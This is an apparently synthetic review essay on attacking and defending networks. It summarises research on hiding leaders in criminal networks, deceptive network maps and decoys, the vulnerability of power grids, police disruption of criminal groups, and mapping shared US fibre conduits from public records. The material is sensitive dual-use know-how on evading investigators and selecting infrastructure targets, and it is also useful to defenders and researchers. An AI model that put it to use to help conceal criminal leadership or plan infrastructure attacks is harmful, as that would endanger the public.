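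One or two rounds had no effect on robustness, even when many changes were allowed. For the same total number of changes, many small rounds worked better than a few large ones. Comparing these results with those from the hijackers' network suggests that disguising a leader takes far fewer changes than making a network hard to break up.

The changes needed for robustness were large compared with the networks. Eight rounds with a budget of six can remove eight links and add as many as 40, and the cocaine ring started with only 40. Yeung and colleagues counted every change equally against the budget. But each contact a criminal group adds is another person who can identify a member, and brings another meeting or call that the police might notice.

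ROAM had almost no effect on the 'Ndrangheta network or the London gang, which were already decentralised and had no dominant member whose role the others could take over. The altered centralised networks were still easier to break up than the decentralised simulated network that Yeung and colleagues used for comparison.

### Hide and seek

In these studies, the leader rewires the network, and the analyst then applies a standard ranking without allowing for the disguise. Game theory can describe a contest in which each side anticipates the other. *A Game of Hide and Seek in Networks* (Bloch, Dutta and Dziubiński, 2020) works out the best moves for a leader who designs a network and a seeker who gets one attempt to find the leader.

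Both sides see the finished network. The leader then secretly takes a position in it while the seeker chooses one member to inspect. If that member is the leader or is directly linked to the leader, the seeker wins. If not, the inspected member drops out of the network, and the leader keeps everyone they can still reach.

Every extra link makes the network harder to split but also gives the seeker a better view. Bloch and colleagues found that the best connected network is always one of two designs:

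- **A ring.** Everyone has two contacts, so each inspection covers three people. The leader chooses a position at random and the seeker inspects a member at random, which gives a 3/n chance of capture in a network of n people. A failed inspection removes one member and leaves the others connected.
- **A core with outer members.** Half the members form a well-connected core, and each of the other half has a link to a different core member. The leader takes a random outer position and the seeker inspects a random core member, which gives a 2/n chance of capture. A failed inspection costs the leader two members, because the outer member attached to the inspected person is cut off.

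Let f(x) be the value to the leader of a network with x members, and β the penalty for being caught. The ring is better when

(n − 3) f(n − 1) − (n − 2) f(n − 2) > β

In a 20-member ring, the leader has a 15% chance of capture and keeps 19 members after escaping. In the core design, the chance is 10% and the leader keeps 18. If a network's value is proportional to its size, the core design is better whatever the penalty for capture. If the value grows with the square of its size, the ring is better unless the penalty exceeds 305, in the same units as the network's value. Leaders who depend on a large, intact organisation should therefore accept a higher risk of capture.

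The best design may also leave some members with no links. When the penalty is high enough, nobody should have any. The seeker's chance of finding the leader then falls to 1/n, but the leader no longer has an organisation.

In the core design, the leader is the most valuable member but has only one link, the fewest a connected member can have. An attacker who ranks members by degree would start with the core, whose members are hubs that connect people and can be replaced. This would do some damage, but the attacker would find the leader only by looking at the core members' contacts.

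Bloch and colleagues cite earlier research in which terrorist networks tended to be stretched out with no central member, while criminal networks tended to have a core. But the Madrid bombers' network was one of the two centralised networks in Yeung and colleagues' data.

Seekers rarely see the whole network in advance. In *Strategic hiding and exploration in networks*, Bloch, Dutta and Dziubiński (2025) gave the seeker only an entry point. Each node the seeker visits reveals its neighbours, as in the local searches described earlier. The paper's examples are an intruder moving through an organisation's computers and police who watch known members of a group to identify others.

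If the hider can afford only the minimum number of links needed to connect n nodes, the best design is a line leading away from the entry point and ending in a star. The hider puts the target at random on one of the star's outer nodes. The seeker does best to keep going deeper, choosing at random among unexplored links, and to return to the most recent node with an unexplored link after reaching a dead end. If the target is d steps from the entry point, the seeker takes on average

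(n + d − 1) / 2

steps to find it. With 100 nodes, that means 50 steps when the target is right next to the entry point and 55 when it is 11 steps away. The number barely changes because the outer nodes of the star look the same from outside, so on average the seeker has to check half of them wherever the star is.

Distance also makes the target harder for its own users to reach, because they have to travel the same route. In the 100-node network, moving the target from one step away to two lengthens the search by only 1%, so the move is worthwhile only if it reduces the target's usefulness to its owner by less than 1%. A hider who needs frequent access should therefore add nodes that look like the target instead of moving the target farther away.

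A single loop can act as a decoy. Suppose a large loop and a short line to the target both start at the entry point. Two of the three links there lead into the loop, so two times out of three the seeker goes all the way round it before trying the line. In a network of 100 nodes with the target next to the entry point, this raises the average search from 50 steps to about 66. But Bloch and colleagues found a search for networks with at most one loop that takes only slightly longer than the search for networks with no loops, so the decoy mainly works against a seeker who has not planned for it.

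### Showing outsiders a false network

Operators of engineered networks often can't rearrange the links, but they may be able to control what outsiders learn about them. *Analysis of Complex Network Attack and Defense Game Strategies* notes that many game models assume both sides have complete information, even though defenders can conceal information or spread false information. The paper also describes a model by Nystrom and others in which attackers must spend resources to learn more about the network.

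Qi, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Attack–Defense Game Model with Multi-Type Attackers Considering Information Dilemma*, studied a defender who keeps some links off the attacker's map. They hide a share α of all links and favour those that join well-connected nodes. When a node's importance is its degree, the probability of hiding the link between nodes with k_i and k_j links comes to

α (k_i + k_j) / 2κ

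In a network with κ = 6, hiding a fifth of all links by this method conceals 35% of the links between a 20-link hub and one-link nodes, but only about 7% of the links between two-link nodes. This lowers hubs' recorded degrees by a larger proportion than other nodes', which random gaps in a map do not do.

A hub with 20 links would still appear to have about 13, so it would probably remain near the top of the ranking. The false map also makes the attacker underestimate the resources needed to attack the hub. In the model, these equal the node's degree, and an attack with too few resources can fail.

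Qi and colleagues simulated two kinds of attacker on scale-free networks of 300 nodes. One sees only the false map, while the other has found the hidden links by reconnaissance or link prediction and knows the true network. The defender doesn't know which kind will attack and has to decide whether to protect nodes with many links or few, counting links on either the true map or the false one.

Hiding links helped against an uninformed attacker, and hiding more links helped more, but it could backfire against an informed attacker. A defender who expects attackers to believe the false map has a reason to protect the nodes that look important on it, which may leave real hubs exposed to an attacker who knows the real network. Underestimating the chance of an informed attacker did more harm than overestimating it.

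*Applying the Bayesian Stackelberg Active Deception Game for Securing Infrastructure Networks* models a defender who shows attackers a false network. This improved the defender's expected result on a scale-free network, including when there were several types of attacker. These results show that deception can help when the defender has a good estimate of who is attacking, but that estimate may be hard to make in practice.

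Deception also loses its effect over time. In *When to Deceive*, Yang and Zhu (2025) modelled a company network in which the defender has several decoys but can activate only a limited number of them. The attacker keeps updating an estimate of which decoy is in use. Once the attacker is confident enough, that decoy has no further value and the defender can't reuse it.

Yang and Zhu calculated the best plan by working backwards from the end of the attack. At each stage, they compared the value of keeping the current decoy with the value of switching to a new one. In their simulations, well-timed switches made the attacker 25% to 50% less likely to reach a critical asset than strategies that never switched. They simulated only one small network, with a five-step attack path, so the size of the benefit may not carry over to real companies.

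Yang and Zhu account for the burden of decoys by limiting how many the defender can use, whereas the payoffs in Qi and colleagues' model include only damage to the network, so the defender can hide links without penalty. In real networks, engineers use traceroute to find faults, so false results meant for outsiders can also mislead customers and neighbouring operators. The operator also has to maintain a true map alongside the false one and make sure its staff use the right one.

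### What a hidden hub still gives away

A hub missing from the attacker's map still has to function as a hub, which can expose it in two ways.

First, a hub's links also appear in its neighbours' records. Suppose that a hub with 100 links keeps its own records secret. An investigator who sees the records of a random 5% of nodes will still find at least one mention of the hub more than 99% of the time, but will find a mention of a node with two links only about 10% of the time. The Twitter search described earlier found popular accounts in much the same way. Hiding a hub therefore requires its neighbours to cooperate, and the bigger the hub, the more neighbours have to do so.

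Second, a hub carries traffic. In a star with 100 outer nodes, every message between two outer nodes passes through the centre. Someone who traced ten such messages would see the centre in all ten, and would see each outer node 0.2 times on average. Removing the centre's links from a published map would not change this, because the messages would still take the same routes.

Rewiring hides a hub better from this kind of observer because it also moves the traffic. In the eight-person example, most routes run through L at first and through A after the larger change, so someone watching messages would focus on A, which is the aim of the ROAM disguise. The drawback is that L has to reach A, F and G through other people.

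Leaders can also reduce their exposure by communicating rarely and through a single intermediary, like the leader in an outer position in Bloch and colleagues' core design. But a seeker who inspects the intermediary finds the leader, and losing the intermediary for any other reason cuts the leader off from the organisation.

These arguments rest on simple arithmetic, not experiments. The rewiring studies rank people only by their links, and the seekers in the games see nodes and links but no messages. An observer also needs access to the traffic. Encryption hides what a message contains but not necessarily who sent it to whom. Yeung and colleagues note that secure communication technology has made criminal organisations harder to detect.

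Knowing what people do can help identify hubs when counting their links fails. Waniek and colleagues conclude that security agencies need tools that account for the kinds of people and relationships in a network, because general-purpose rankings are so easy to manipulate. Some relationships are also difficult to hide. Waniek and Rahwan give the examples of family ties and transactions on public record, and their method lets a group mark such links as impossible to remove.

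## Why the best target on a map may do little damage

Most of the studies described so far judge an attack by how much of the giant component is left. Artime and colleagues trace this to the assumption that any system must be connected to work. But a network can stop working while it is still connected, and one that has split up can carry on in smaller groups or repair itself.

How much this matters depends on whether the attacker wants to break the network into pieces, degrade its performance, or control what it does. The thresholds in the earlier sections apply to breaking a network into pieces. The evidence on degrading performance comes mainly from simulations of power grids and criminal groups, and there is very little evidence on control.

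### Power grids

An email needs only one working route, whereas electric current spreads over all available routes. More of the current flows along lines with low reactance, which is a measure of how strongly a line opposes alternating current.

Suppose two lines connect a generator to a town that uses 100 units of power. One line has three times the reactance of the other, so it carries 25 units while the other carries 75. If the busier line fails, the map still shows a connection to the town, but all 100 units have to flow through the remaining line. If that line can carry only 60, safety equipment will disconnect it and the town will lose power.

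Many map-based models of cascading failure assume that a failed node's load moves to its nearest neighbours. *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?* (Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack, 2010) gives an example in which the current takes a different route around the failure and one of the neighbours ends up carrying no current.

They then compared three measures of damage on 40 areas of the eastern North American grid, each with 336 to 1,473 nodes, and on a standard test network of 300 nodes. Two of the measures need little more than a map. Path length is the average distance between nodes, and connectivity loss is the average share of generators that a node can no longer reach. For the third measure, blackout size, they simulated the power flows, disconnected any overloaded lines and repeated both steps until no more lines failed. Blackout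 size is the demand that the grid can then no longer supply.

In each simulation, Hines and colleagues removed up to ten nodes, choosing them at random, by degree, by betweenness, or by how much power they carried (most first or least first). Removing ten random nodes caused a 20% blackout on average. Removing the ten that carried the most power caused a 72% blackout, and removing the ten that carried the least caused a 5% blackout.

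Attacks on nodes with high degree, high betweenness or high power flow did more damage than random failure on all three measures, so the map contained useful information. But the worst attack depended on the measure. Attacks by betweenness lengthened paths the most, attacks by degree caused the greatest connectivity loss, and attacks on the nodes carrying the most power caused the largest blackouts.

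The measures also agreed poorly on the outcome of any single attack. The table shows the correlation between connectivity loss and blackout size in the 40 areas.

| How the attack chose nodes | Correlation |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.21 |
| Highest degree | 0.62 |
| Highest betweenness | 0.14 |
| Most power carried | 0.55 |
| Least power carried | 0.29 |
| All simulations together | 0.48 |

A correlation of 0.48 means that connectivity loss accounts for less than a quarter of the variation in blackout size. Connectivity loss gave a rough lower limit on blackout size, because cascades could make the damage much worse. Many simulations with connectivity loss under 10% ended in very large blackouts.

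Relying on a map alone can also cause false alarms. In 2009, Wang and Rong used a map-based model to argue that attacks on nodes carrying little load could cause disproportionately large failures in the US grid. Hines and colleagues note that governments and the media paid attention to this kind of work. Their own average of 5% for such attacks suggests otherwise, although the two papers measure load differently.

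Hines and colleagues also simplified the physics and the actions of grid operators, and they did not compare their results with real blackouts. Their study therefore shows that two kinds of model give different results. The flow model includes physical laws, which is a good reason to trust it more.

A later study, *Centrality-based Structural-Electrical Contingency Screening and Transmission Reinforcement Prioritization* (Tiwari, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2026), found similar disagreement for the loss of single lines in a standard 39-node test network. It ranked the lines by how much each loss changed three map-based measures, and compared these rankings with the strain each loss put on the remaining lines. The rank correlations were only 0.32 for betweenness, 0.22 for a version of betweenness that spreads current over all routes, and 0.20 for closeness, even though the map included the reactance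 of every line and so held more information than a plain list of links. A ranking based on estimated power flows reached 0.81.

These figures are averages over eight patterns of demand, which Tiwari and colleagues created by varying the load at each node by up to 30%. The strain caused by losing a line depends on who is using power at the time. An attacker with a perfect map but no demand data would therefore still lack much of what determines the damage.

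Ranking targets one at a time can also hide the effect of losing two together. Tiwari and colleagues found that for 115 of the 547 pairs of lines they evaluated, losing both lines added at least 5% more strain than the sum of their separate effects. In the worst case, the combined effect was more than seven times the sum. However, the test network is small, and strain on lines is not the same as a blackout.

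Map-based rankings are still common in power grid research. An appendix to *Scenario-Based Optimization of Network Resilience* (2025) lists more than ten grid studies that rank nodes by degree, betweenness or both, including several published between 2016 and 2021.

### Where connection is the function

Connectivity is a much better measure of damage when a network's purpose is to let its members reach each other, because the size of the giant component then measures the loss of function almost directly. If a share S of the nodes is in the giant component and all other pieces are tiny, the share of pairs that can still exchange messages is about S². With half the nodes in the giant component, about a quarter of the original pairs can communicate, and with a tenth, about 1% can.

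Members may also need to reach each other quickly, so removing hubs that shorten many routes can degrade a communication network well before it breaks up, as happened on the Internet map in the first section. *Disrupting drive-by download networks on Twitter*, a study of accounts that spread malicious links, distinguishes between breaking up the connections in a network and reducing the reach of its key members. It describes most key accounts as either hubs or brokers, which connect many other nodes. Both kinds of account are visible on a good map.

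Connectivity also predicts some of the damage in power grids. Tiwari and colleagues left 11 of the 46 lines out of their comparison because losing any one of them would split the network. The low correlations therefore apply only to the other 35 lines, and a map is most informative about the 11 they left out.

Even a map of a communication network is useful only to the extent that its links are relevant. *Assessing police topological efficiency in a major sting operation* (da Cunha, MacCarron and colleagues, 2020) mapped a dark-web forum for child abuse material, linking users through the topics they viewed. The Brazilian Federal Police raided the forum between 2014 and 2016. Only 7.4% of users shared relevant content, and police would have had to remove about 60% of this group to break up its connections completely. The actual arrests had about the same effect on the network as removing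 users at random.

Arresting people who abuse children has value whatever it does to the network, so the operation did not necessarily fail. Users of a forum also meet through the site itself, which does not appear as a node on a map of its users. As long as the site stays online, the remaining users can find each other.

### Groups that replace lost members

In a simulated attack, a removed node usually stays removed and its neighbours do nothing, but members of a criminal group can look for a replacement. Public Safety Canada's *Criminal Network Disruption* (2016) summarises a 2014 study of illegal cannabis growing in the Netherlands, in which Duijn, Kashirin and Sloot tested what happens when members look for replacements.

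The researchers combined police intelligence collected between January 2008 and January 2012 with arrest records from the same region and period. They kept only the people in the resulting network who were involved in growing cannabis. They also identified the roles the business needed, such as coordinators, shop owners who supply growing equipment, and specialists who tamper with the electricity supply. Only some of these roles were common and easy to refill.

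*The Paradox of Intervention* (2025) simulated five ways of removing people from a network. Two targeted people in influential positions, two targeted people with valuable skills or roles, and one chose people at random. After each removal, the removed person's contacts searched their own networks for a replacement, choosing candidates by number of contacts, by social closeness, or at random.

None of the five strategies effectively disrupted the network, and in some cases it became more efficient. The average distance between members also fell. Public Safety Canada's summary gives no efficiency figures, but a small example shows how removing someone can make a network more efficient.

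A common measure of a network's efficiency is the average, across all pairs of members, of one divided by the number of steps between them. Five people in a chain, each dealing only with the people next to them, have an efficiency of 0.64. If police arrest the person in the middle and the two people on either side start dealing with each other directly, the remaining four have an efficiency of 0.72. The group has lost one person's skills, but goods and messages now pass through fewer people. Part of the increase comes from having fewer members.

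Public Safety Canada's summary attributes the increase to slack in the original network, which had no reason to reorganise until police put pressure on it. It also reports that action worked better against recently formed networks than against older ones. Repeated removals might still succeed in the long run, because a more efficient network is easier to see, and police can then identify the replacements.

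Some direct evidence shows that a network can recover. The criminologist Berlusconi used court documents from an unusual investigation in which police arrested a key member of a drug trafficking network but kept monitoring the others for another year. The remaining members put security ahead of efficiency and went on working together. This is a single case, but it shows how a real network responded to a removal, whereas in simulations the response has to be assumed.

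A much larger operation also seems to have had only a short-lived effect. *The Paradox of Intervention* (van Elteren, Vasconcelos and Lees, 2025) cites Operation Venetic, in which police in France, the UK and the Netherlands made more than 800 arrests in 2020. Within months, Dutch authorities reported massive drug seizures in Rotterdam, and UK drug markets soon rebounded to record levels. Large seizures can reflect more policing as well as more trafficking, so by themselves they are weak evidence of a rebound.

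Van Elteren and colleagues built a model in which people decide both whether to take part in crime and whom to work with. People gain from contacts whose roles complement their own, but each contact also adds risk. The researchers fitted the model to Dutch police intelligence from 2006 to 2023, then simulated arrests, informants and programmes that help people leave crime.

In the model, arresting the people with the highest betweenness temporarily reduced both crime and the number of links. Some interventions left more crime but fewer visible links, which the researchers call "criminal opacity amplification". An observer who looked only at the network's size or density would count these interventions as successes. The model was sensitive to its starting conditions, and crime levels after an intervention could differ from the baseline by up to 50%, so its results are better read as possible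 outcomes than as forecasts.

The University of Amsterdam's *Could police crackdowns actually help criminal networks* (2025) appears to describe the version of this work published that December in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. It reports that arrests can fragment a network, but that the network then re-forms as smaller, more organised groups instead of collapsing.

Studies disagree about whether central people are still the best targets when a network can recover. *Criminal network vulnerabilities and adaptations* (2017) compared targeting by betweenness, degree, key connections, money and access to precursor chemicals, with and without adaptation. Targeting by betweenness disrupted the networks in the fewest steps. Replacements in the study needed the right skill to complete the supply chain, which makes recovery harder than if any acquaintance could step in.

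In simulations based on a real street gang, *Structural resilience and recovery of a criminal network after disruption* found that removing the most central and highest-ranking members did the greatest immediate damage, but that the network became more compact over the long term. The apparent disagreement about whether such removals work is therefore partly about when to measure the damage.

The best target also depends on the size of the attack. *The responsiveness of criminal networks to intentional attacks* (Duxbury and Haynie, 2020) simulated attacks on a dark-web drug market using records of 16,847 exchanges between 7,295 users. Removing the most structurally important users worked when the attack was large. When the attack affected only a small part of the market, removing many poorly connected users or flooding the market with confusing signals prevented more trade. A list of hubs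 may therefore be of little use to an attacker who is trying to degrade a market.

All of these results depend on how quickly a network recovers. *Topology, robustness, and structural controllability*, a study of Brazilian police intelligence, notes that results for a fixed network still apply if police can make a series of removals before the network adjusts. Suppose breaking up a group takes 20 arrests. If police make four arrests a month and the group finds three equally good replacements a month, the job takes 20 months instead of five, and if the group finds four, the job never ends. The study had only a single snapshot of the network, so it could not estimate the recovery time. An earlier version, *The web of federal crimes in Brazil* (2017), notes that arresting people cuts their links but does not delete them from the network, since they may return.

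Police who measure only connectivity may also be measuring the wrong thing. *Efficient Disruption of Criminal Networks through Multi-Objective Genetic Algorithms* (2026) argues that disruption should ultimately reduce the harm a group causes, and that police should choose measures that suit their objective. The size of the network's largest connected piece and the average distance between members don't measure harm directly.

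### When hubs cost more to remove

Most of the thresholds in this literature are measured by the number of nodes removed, as if each one took the same effort to remove. A well-connected node may be better protected, cost more to buy or put up more resistance. If so, the best targets may not be the best-connected nodes.

Suppose a network of 100 nodes has two possible targets. One is a hub with 40 links, 30 of which lead to nodes with no other connection. The other is a connector with two links, one to the rest of the network and one to an otherwise isolated group of 20 nodes. Counting the target itself, removing the hub cuts 31 nodes off from the largest piece, and removing the connector cuts off 21.

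| Target | Links | Nodes cut off | Damage per unit if every removal costs 1 | Damage per unit if each link costs 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hub | 40 | 31 | 31 | 0.8 |
| Connector | 2 | 21 | 21 | 10.5 |

If the hub and the connector take equal effort to attack, the hub is the better target. If effort is proportional to the number of links, attacking the connector does about 13 times as much damage per unit of effort. The connector becomes the better target once the hub takes more than about one and a half times as much effort to attack (31 divided by 21), so a modest difference in protection is enough.

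Ren, Gleinig and colleagues (2018) studied this problem on real networks in *Generalized Network Dismantling*. They measured the effort of removing a node by the number of links it still had, so the total effort was the share of all links destroyed. Their method looks for a way to divide the network with little effort, removes the set of nodes that touches every link across the divide for the least effort, and then repeats this on each part.

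On an online social network, a leading conventional method removed only 5% of the nodes to shrink the giant component to 80% of its original size, but these included all the large hubs and held 40% of the links. Random removal of as many links did slightly better, shrinking the giant component to about 75%. The cost-aware method shrank it to 62% by removing that many links, and needed to remove only half as many to reach 80%.

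On four other networks, Ren and colleagues measured the cost of halving the giant component.

| Network | Cost-aware method, share of links | Conventional method, share of links |
|---|---|---|
| People linked by crimes | 3% | 10% |
| Political corruption | 14% | 19% |
| Political blogs | 55% | 65% |
| Online social network | 69% | 91% |

The blog and social networks both have about 27 links per node. In networks this dense, an attacker has to destroy more than half of the links whichever method they use. An attack on the crime network needs to destroy far fewer, probably because a few nodes with modest numbers of links hold its parts together. *Human Trafficking in Mexico* (2022) applied the same method to a trafficking network. One of the first people the method selected had close to the average number of contacts but was crucial to communication between others.

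Ren and colleagues also simulated closing airports as a quarantine measure, treating the disruption from each closure as proportional to passenger numbers rather than the number of links. Shrinking the giant component to 80% affected 6% of passengers with their method and 25% with the conventional one.

In *Unveiling Explosive Vulnerability of Networks through Edge Collective Behavior*, Peng, Fan and colleagues (2023) removed links one at a time instead of all of a node's links at once. An attacker who can do this spends effort only on the links that matter.

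These results depend on the assumed costs. Ren and colleagues used a node's number of links as a stand-in for the cost of removing it because they had no other information, and nobody has shown that real costs rise in exact proportion to the number of links. If a hub is exposed and poorly defended, attacking it first is still the best plan. But when hubs have high removal costs, a list of them is much less useful to an attacker. In the social network above, an attacker with no information did slightly better for the same cost than one who went after the hubs. Finding the low-cost connectors requires a good map of the whole network and an estimate of what each removal would cost.

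### Taking control of a network

An attacker who wants to control a network needs it to keep working, so removing its hubs would work against that goal. The nodes that matter most to this attacker may also not be the hubs. In control theory, driver nodes are the ones an outsider has to steer directly in order to steer all the others.

In a star with 100 outer nodes, removing the centre disconnects every node from the others. Steering the centre alone does not give full control, because the outer nodes respond only to the centre and so all move in step. In the simplest version of the theory, an outsider must steer at least 99 of the 101 nodes directly to put each node in any chosen state. An outsider can in principle steer a chain of 101 nodes from one end, but removing its middle node leaves two connected pieces of 50.

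The Brazilian police intelligence study calculated that removing about 2% of the nodes would be enough to disrupt the network, but that controlling it would require about 20%. The paper suggests reaching the people in that 20% through better access to education or sanitation, in the hope that changes in their behaviour would spread to others.

The researchers calculated that figure from a map, using simple rules for how people influence each other, and did not observe anyone steering the network. An attacker may also want much less than full control. Someone who only wants to spread a false message can start with a hub, because it reaches many nodes directly.

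Van Elteren and colleagues simulated informants who stay in the network after police recruit them, which comes closer to a test of control. Their preprint favours recruiting people with many contacts in one passage but describes random recruitment as most effective in another. The simulations measured how much crime took place, not whether police could direct what the group did.

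## How well defenders know their own networks

The deception models described earlier assume that the defender has the true map and decides how much of it outsiders see. However, Liu and colleagues remark in passing that even the people in control of a network often know only a small part of its structure. The three papers they cite are theoretical studies of observing and controlling networks, not surveys of operators. More direct evidence comes from a few cases, all more than ten years old, in which outsiders learned a network's structure and compared it with what insiders knew.

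### What one attacker claimed to know

The strongest claim comes from Rob Joyce, who in 2016 was head of Tailored Access Operations, the unit of the US National Security Agency that breaks into foreign computer networks. In *Disrupting Nation State Hackers* (Joyce, 2016), a talk at a security conference, he said that in many cases "we know networks better than the people who designed and run them", according to The Register (2016). eWeek's *NSA Gives Advice on Defending Against Nation State Attackers* attributes this knowledge to the time the unit spends studying its targets.

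Joyce was in a good position to know, but his remark is not a measurement. His hacking unit would have learned most about the networks it managed to enter, and those may well be the ones whose owners kept poor records. As its head, he also had some reason to make the unit sound formidable. On the other hand, he was advising defenders, mainly to know every device and technology in their networks.

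Joyce was also describing knowledge that takes time and access to gain. An intruder can see which devices are actually connected, while the owner may be relying on the designers' plan. This local information, of the kind discussed earlier, can give the intruder a better map than the owner has of the parts the intruder has reached, but not a map of the whole network.

### Mapping fibre from public records

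Sean Gorman, a doctoral student at George Mason University in Virginia, showed how much an outsider could learn from public sources. He mapped the fibre-optic cables that carry US internet and telephone traffic, along with the businesses that depend on them, and used mathematical formulas to look for critical links. Blumenfeld (2003) reported in the Washington Post that all his material came from the internet and none of it was classified.

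Gorman and his research partner, Laurie Schintler, presented the work to chief information officers from the country's largest financial companies. When they clicked on a single cable running into an office, the names of 25 telecommunications providers appeared. A company that bought its main line from one of those providers and its backup from another could have lost both at once. Catherine Allen, who ran the industry's technology group, described the audience as "amazed" and "concerned" at how much their systems depended on each other. They decided to hold an exercise with the telecommunications industry that summer to simulate a combined cyber attack and bombing.

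The executives evidently hadn't known about these dependencies, but they were the providers' customers and did not run the cables. Each of the 25 providers presumably knew that it had a line there, and the cable's owner presumably knew who was using it, but this information had not reached the people planning for failures.

Officials wanted to restrict the research. Richard Clarke, until recently the White House's cyberterrorism chief, said Gorman should hand it in for his grade, and then he and his professor should burn it. Brenton Greene of the Department of Homeland Security praised the work but called it a "cookbook" for exploiting the country's weaknesses and advised against distributing it openly. The university imposed security rules on the laboratory and decided that Gorman would publish only the most general parts.

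In CNN's *A Virginia Students Dissertation Exposes U.S. Infrastruction Weak Spots* (2003), a department spokesman, Gordon Johndroe, said the danger came from putting all the information together in one report. ScienceBlog's *George Mason University at Forefront of Homeland Security Efforts* quotes him as saying that the department's own infrastructure unit was doing this type of work. The government may therefore have known about some of the weak points already, although the unit may not have found the same ones.

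According to Rappaport's *On the Map*, a profile from the university, the dispute ended when Gorman assured the department that he could publish the dissertation and put the more sensitive material in a separate report. He later co-founded a mapping company, and the department became one of its main clients.

### Twenty providers in the same trenches

With Gorman's detailed results unpublished, other researchers could not check them. Durairajan, Barford and colleagues (2015), in *InterTubes*, describe earlier maps of US long-haul fibre, citing an article about Gorman's dissertation as one example, as of uncertain quality and impossible to reproduce. They built a new map entirely from public sources, so that others could repeat the work. It shows conduits, the tubes or trenches that can hold the cables of several companies, and they made it in four steps:

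1. They began with nine providers whose published maps gave exact routes. This produced 512 conduits.
2. They checked the routes against public records, including lease agreements, environmental impact statements and permissions to build along roads and railways.
3. They added 11 providers whose maps showed only the places at each end of a link, and provisionally placed each link along the nearest known road or railway.
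4. They searched public records again to confirm or correct those placements.

The final map has 542 conduits. The 11 providers added in the third step together used 347 conduits, 317 of which were already on the map. Companies share conduits because digging a new trench costs far more than running a cable through an existing conduit.

| Providers using the conduit (out of 20) | Number of conduits | Share of all conduits |
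|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 542 | 100% |
| At least 2 | 486 | 90% |
| At least 3 | 343 | 63% |
| At least 4 | 290 | 54% |
| At least 18 | 12 | 2% |

Parts of the method probably exaggerate how much companies share trenches. Durairajan and colleagues counted a link as long-haul if it was at least 30 miles long, connected places with at least 100,000 people, or had at least two providers using it, so a short link between small places could enter the map only if companies shared it. Placing links along the nearest known route could also put two companies' cables in the same trench when they run separately, if no record corrected the mistake.

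Other gaps have the opposite effect, making the map undercount the networks that use a conduit. The map covers 20 providers, but the Internet has more than 40,000 separately run networks, many of which rent capacity from larger ones. To look for missing users, Durairajan and colleagues overlaid about 4.9 million traceroute measurements from early 2014 on the map and used router names to infer which companies' equipment the traffic had crossed. On one conduit where the map showed 18 providers, they found signs of another 13.

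The map is therefore a better guide to which conduits are most heavily shared than to the exact number of companies in each. Durairajan and colleagues acknowledge that the map is incomplete.

### Why the providers may not notice

A conduit that many providers use is a kind of hub. If each conduit is a node linked to every provider that uses it, the 12 conduits in the last row of the table have at least 18 links each. But a provider's own records show only its own link to each conduit it uses, so it can't tell from them whether it shares a conduit with 17 other companies or is the only user.

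If two of the 20 providers are picked at random, there is an 81% chance that both use a given conduit with 18 providers, and a 3% chance for a conduit with four. A few companies sharing their maps would probably find most of the heavily shared conduits, much as a small sample of Twitter users was enough to find the most popular accounts.

Providers have reasons to avoid such comparisons. Blumenfeld reports that businesses worry about losing customers' confidence, being liable for security lapses and showing competitors their weaknesses. In a discussion of an academic paper on shared long-haul routes, Rod Beck wrote on a network operators' mailing list that academics struggle to obtain fibre maps because the industry treats virtually everything as proprietary (quoted in Donelan, 2015). That secrecy can also keep the maps from other providers.

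Information can also fail to be shared within a single company. Durairajan and colleagues say that details of conduit sharing are "often opaque to higher layers", meaning the systems that route traffic over the cables. This makes it harder to choose backup paths that will survive the loss of a conduit.

Suppose a company has two lines to the same office, and each is down 1% of the time. If the lines fail independently, both are down 0.01% of the time, or about 53 minutes a year. But if half of each line's downtime comes from damage to a conduit that both lines use, both are down about 0.5% of the time, or 44 hours a year. A map that shows only providers and offices would look the same in both cases.

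Durairajan and colleagues did not ask providers what they already knew. Many of the records they used were leases and agreements that the providers had signed, so somebody at each company must once have known about the arrangement. The study shows that the facts were scattered across companies and public agencies, but it is weaker evidence that the companies' engineers were unaware of them.

Regulators also had incomplete information. The US Federal Communications Commission's National Broadband Plan recommended that the commission improve its information on the location of poles, ducts, conduits and rights of way. Durairajan and colleagues point out that such data would have saved them much of their search, and that Germany was already mapping it systematically.

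Most of the benefit of knowing about shared conduits comes from a few of them. For the 12 most heavily shared conduits, Durairajan and colleagues calculated that a provider could substantially reduce its shared risk by using, on average, one or two existing conduits it did not already use. When they tried to improve the routes for all 542 conduits, many were already the best available, and the further gains were small. A provider therefore does not need a perfect map of everyone's cables, as long as it knows which few conduits to avoid relying on.

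The team released its map through a data portal run by the Department of Homeland Security, which had also helped to fund the work. Twelve years earlier, the same department had not wanted Gorman's data published. The researchers still did not calculate how many cuts would split the country's long-haul network, because they thought the figure had security implications. They noted that a split is very unlikely once undersea cables are counted.

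### How much public data gives an attacker

The two fibre studies show that outsiders can assemble a useful map from public records. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many US federal agencies restricted access to their public maps and databases, often in a hurry and without much guidance. The agency now called the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency asked the research organisation RAND to examine whether, and how much, this material would help an attacker.

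RAND's *Publicly Available Federal Geospatial Information of Little Unique Use to Terrorists* (2004) summarises a study that began by analysing hypothetical attacks on different kinds of target to work out what information attackers would need. The researchers then searched more than 5,000 federal web pages and identified 465 programmes, offices and major initiatives that published geographic information. From these they chose the 629 datasets that looked most likely to contain sensitive details about important sites.

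Researchers rated each dataset on whether it would be useful to an attacker and whether the same information was available elsewhere. To judge availability, they looked at more than 300 non-federal sources, including companies, universities and local governments.

| Result | Share of the 629 datasets |
|---|---|
| Potentially useful to an attacker | Under 6% |
| Potentially useful and not readily available elsewhere | Under 1% (four databases) |
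| Essential to an attack | None |

By the time the study appeared, agencies had withdrawn the four databases or put them behind passwords. The researchers had chosen datasets because they looked sensitive, so the share of useful ones among all federal geographic data was probably even lower. The ratings depend on the researchers' judgement, however, and RAND concluded only that public federal data of special benefit to attackers is probably scarce, not that there is none.

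A dataset that failed the second test, on availability, might still help an attacker, but the attacker could get the same facts from a company's website or a county map. The low figure therefore suggests that withdrawing federal data would do little to keep the information from attackers.

RAND also reported that information for choosing a target is abundant, while information for planning an attack on it is scarce. Many sources show where things are, but planning involves details such as a site's internal layout and current security practices, which attackers are more likely to learn by direct observation or from people with expertise. Finding a network's hubs is mainly part of choosing a target, the stage for which public information is most plentiful.

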